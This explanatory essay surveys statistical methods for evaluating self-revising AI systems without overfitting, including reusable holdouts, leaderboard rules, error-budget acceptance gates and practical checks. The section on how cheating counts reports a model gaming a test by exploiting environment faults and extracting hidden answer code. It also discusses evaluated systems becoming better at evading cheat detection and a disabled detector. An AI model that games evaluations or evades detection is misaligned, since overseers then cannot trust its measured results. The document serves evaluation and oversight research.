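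With high probability, all of Thresholdout's answers are close to the true values. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few hypotheses overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit on these bad hypotheses as growing with the square of the set's size. But the constants in the proof are so large that for 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 5 points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out cases. The experiment by Dwork and colleagues succeeded with less cautious settings, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it.

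*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a simpler remedy for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see a score each time. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can exploit these scores by submitting random yes-or-no answers, keeping the submissions that score at least 50 percent, and combining them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers, 500 random submissions are enough to raise the public score to about 58 percent, while accuracy on other cases stays at 50 percent.

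The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the best score so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so entrants can't accumulate small gains from luck. Its error guarantee covers only the best score. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's error limit grows by only about 26 percent. Halving that limit takes roughly eight times as many test cases.

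The Ladder has two drawbacks for a self-revising system. It gives a rejected variant no score of its own, so the system needs other tasks to find out what went wrong. Its protection also weakens if many copies of a system receive separate feedback from the same test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

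Reusing a test does not always cause serious harm. Blum and Hardt recomputed the leaderboard of a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions and found little overfitting even under ordinary scoring. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

### Gates with an error budget

A gate that decides whether to accept each change can also limit errors over the system's whole life. In one version of Wu and colleagues' method, the system may use a statistical test with an error rate of

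αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

for the kth change it tests, where δ is the total error budget. With a budget of 5 percent, a change that brings no improvement has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing the first test and a 0.045 percent chance of passing the tenth. These chances never add up to more than 5 percent, so that is the limit on the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. Each test has to use valid new evidence, and the measure of success has to stay the same.

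Good changes are also less likely to pass the later tests. Wu and colleagues calculate that a change that beats the old version in 55 percent of comparisons would pass 28.7 percent of the time with an error rate of 5 percent and at most 512 comparisons. With the lower error rate allowed for the tenth test, it would pass only 4.6 percent of the time.

They also simulated a system that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation. When the system accepted any change that did better in eight quick comparisons, 76.5 percent of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19 percent. This took 8.9 times as many comparisons. But testing each change at a fixed 5 percent error rate, with no lifetime budget, also produced no errors and took slightly fewer comparisons. Most of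 the benefit in this case came from retesting promising changes on new evidence.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several gates on language-model agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflows. The agents had 30 rounds and reused a pool of 200 validation tasks. A greedy gate accepted any change that raised the validation score. On average, 45.6 percent of the changes it accepted did not improve performance on separate test tasks. The researchers' own gate, TRUST, reduced this to 2.8 percent. Of two gates based on Wu and colleagues' approach, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes in 30 runs.

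Despite its errors, the greedy gate raised scores by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 for TRUST. Many of the bad changes it accepted must have been small, and it also accepted far more of the good ones than TRUST, which accepted only 11 to 21 percent of the real improvements proposed. TRUST's clearest advantage was stability. Scores under the greedy gate fell at some stage by an average of 5 points from their highest level, while scores under TRUST hardly fell.

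TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under the experiment's settings, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 30 percent of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. It also depends on a correction for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues give no method for calculating the right size of that correction from data.

An accepted change can also alter the tasks the system receives next. A customer-service agent that becomes generous with refunds will attract more people who want refunds, so earlier test cases no longer represent its work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a gate that has an error budget with a correction for such shifts, but does not prove that the combination is safe.

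### When a self-modifying system can still learn

These gates evaluate one change at a time. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask how a system's whole series of changes affects its ability to learn from data. They use a standard definition in which a task is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to reach them, whatever distribution the examples come from. Accuracy here means how close the learner comes to the best hypothesis available to it.

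How much a good fit proves depends on the learner's capacity, which can be measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner divides points on a line into "yes" and "no" by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can match any labels on ten points, even labels from coin flips, so a perfect fit to those points proves nothing. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can keep increasing its capacity faster than it gathers evidence.

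Wang and colleagues prove that learnability is preserved under self-modification if and only if the hypotheses the system could ever reach, taken together, have a fixed limit on their capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough. Suppose each version is a fixed list of answers. One list has a capacity of zero because it can label the cases in only one way. But if the system can always replace it with another list, the reachable lists together can match any labels.

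They propose a "Two-Gate" rule that keeps the system within such a limit. Before anyone looks at the validation data, the designer fixes a family of hypotheses with limited capacity. The system may accept a new hypothesis only if it belongs to that family and

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ).

Here ε is chosen so that, with high probability, every hypothesis in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. The validation data may make the new hypothesis look up to ε better than it is and the old one up to ε worse, so the rule subtracts 2ε from the measured improvement. Every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30 percent and τ is 1 percentage point, the system can make at most 30 changes.

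Under these conditions, the system can use the same validation set for any number of changes, because ε already covers the whole family. If the validation results influence the family or the thresholds, the system needs new data or a method such as Thresholdout.

An error bound that covers a whole family of hypotheses can be much looser than a bound for a single hypothesis. The table leaves out τ and uses a standard formula for a finite family of N hypotheses, ε = √[ln(2N/0.05)/(2n)], with n = 10,000 validation tasks and 95 percent confidence.

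| Family fixed in advance | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| Two frozen versions | 3 points |
| About a million programs | 6 points |
| All programs of 1,000 bits | 37 points |
| All programs of 10,000 bits | 118 points |

No change can improve a score by 118 points, and 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 characters of code. Limiting the length of an agent's code therefore satisfies the theorem but gives no useful guarantee. A realistic guarantee would need a much smaller family or a new test for each frozen version. But the formula describes the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern learning systems often do far better than such limits predict.

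The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution and that the system cannot weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues point out that a second gate to control changes to the first would also need protection, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. Their result is most useful as a warning that a rising validation score can't justify unlimited changes.

### When the score depends on how cheating counts

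All of these methods assume that the evaluator can tell success from failure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that it could not make this distinction for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. During testing, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the environment and broke the rules of some tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

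| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three are based on the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

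More tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but would not show which row to use. All three estimates also depend on METR having detected the cheating. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have become better at avoiding detection. A self-revising store could become better at avoiding detection without any intention to deceive, because if it deletes every note that leads to detected cheating, the notes that lead to undetected cheating remain and are credited with the results.

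### Practical checks compared

| Check | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading entries | Expert time | Effects that are not obvious from the text |
| Recording where entries came from | Storage and careful logging | False lessons from real events |
| Removing an entry and retesting | Many repeated tests | Duplicates and interactions |
| Fresh tests after each rewrite | A new set of tasks each time | Rare faults and new kinds of task |
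| Staged release with rollback | Delay and monitoring | Rare or slow harm, and actions nobody can undo |
| Protected evaluator | The system cannot improve it | A poor measure or falsified evidence |

Reading is practical for a small text store, though not for a model's weights. A person could read 248 notes in about four hours, at one minute each. But although Lenat could read H59 in full, he did not understand at first why its rating was so high.

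A record of origins should link each entry to the tasks, results and earlier entries that produced it, so that if a source turns out to be wrong, people can find every entry that depends on it. But a lesson can have an accurate record and still not be sensible, as the customer-service agent's lesson about refunds shows.

Removing an entry gives better evidence of what it does, but detecting a small effect takes many tasks. If an agent succeeds about half the time, detecting a 2-percentage-point change in its success rate takes roughly 5,000 tasks with the entry and another 5,000 without it, although fewer may be enough if both versions attempt the same tasks. The results can also mislead when entries overlap or interact. If two notes are duplicates, both look useless because removing either one changes nothing. Two payment notes that cause double payments only in combination both look wrong,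 since removing either one stops the problem.

An agent that adds a note after every task would need 300 new tests per task to reliably confirm that its failure rate stays below 1 percent. Revising in batches reduces the number of tests needed. With a text store, a tester can also check which notes the agent would now retrieve for each old test and rerun only the tests where the retrieved notes have changed. This shortcut does not work for changes to the weights, because they can affect any answer. The old tests also gradually lose their value as held-out evidence.

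Staged release gives a new version to a few users first, which exposes the system to situations that no tester thought of. However, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. When a fault does appear, rollback restores the system's store but does not undo its actions in the outside world, such as an order for forty printers. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about resources that a system has already spent.

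A protected evaluator requires few resources to run. In Wu and colleagues' design, the system cannot alter the scoring, the acceptance test or the record of the remaining error budget, and it cannot bypass the controls on the confirmation data. Protection doesn't improve a poor measure, though. It also has to cover the evidence, not just the score, as the disabled detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment showed.

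A designer with a limited budget should probably begin with good records and a protected evaluator, which are cheap, and save fresh tests for versions that people will use. Those versions should stay frozen until the next round of tests, or the results will be for a version no longer in use. However, a frozen agent may keep repeating a serious mistake until the next release.
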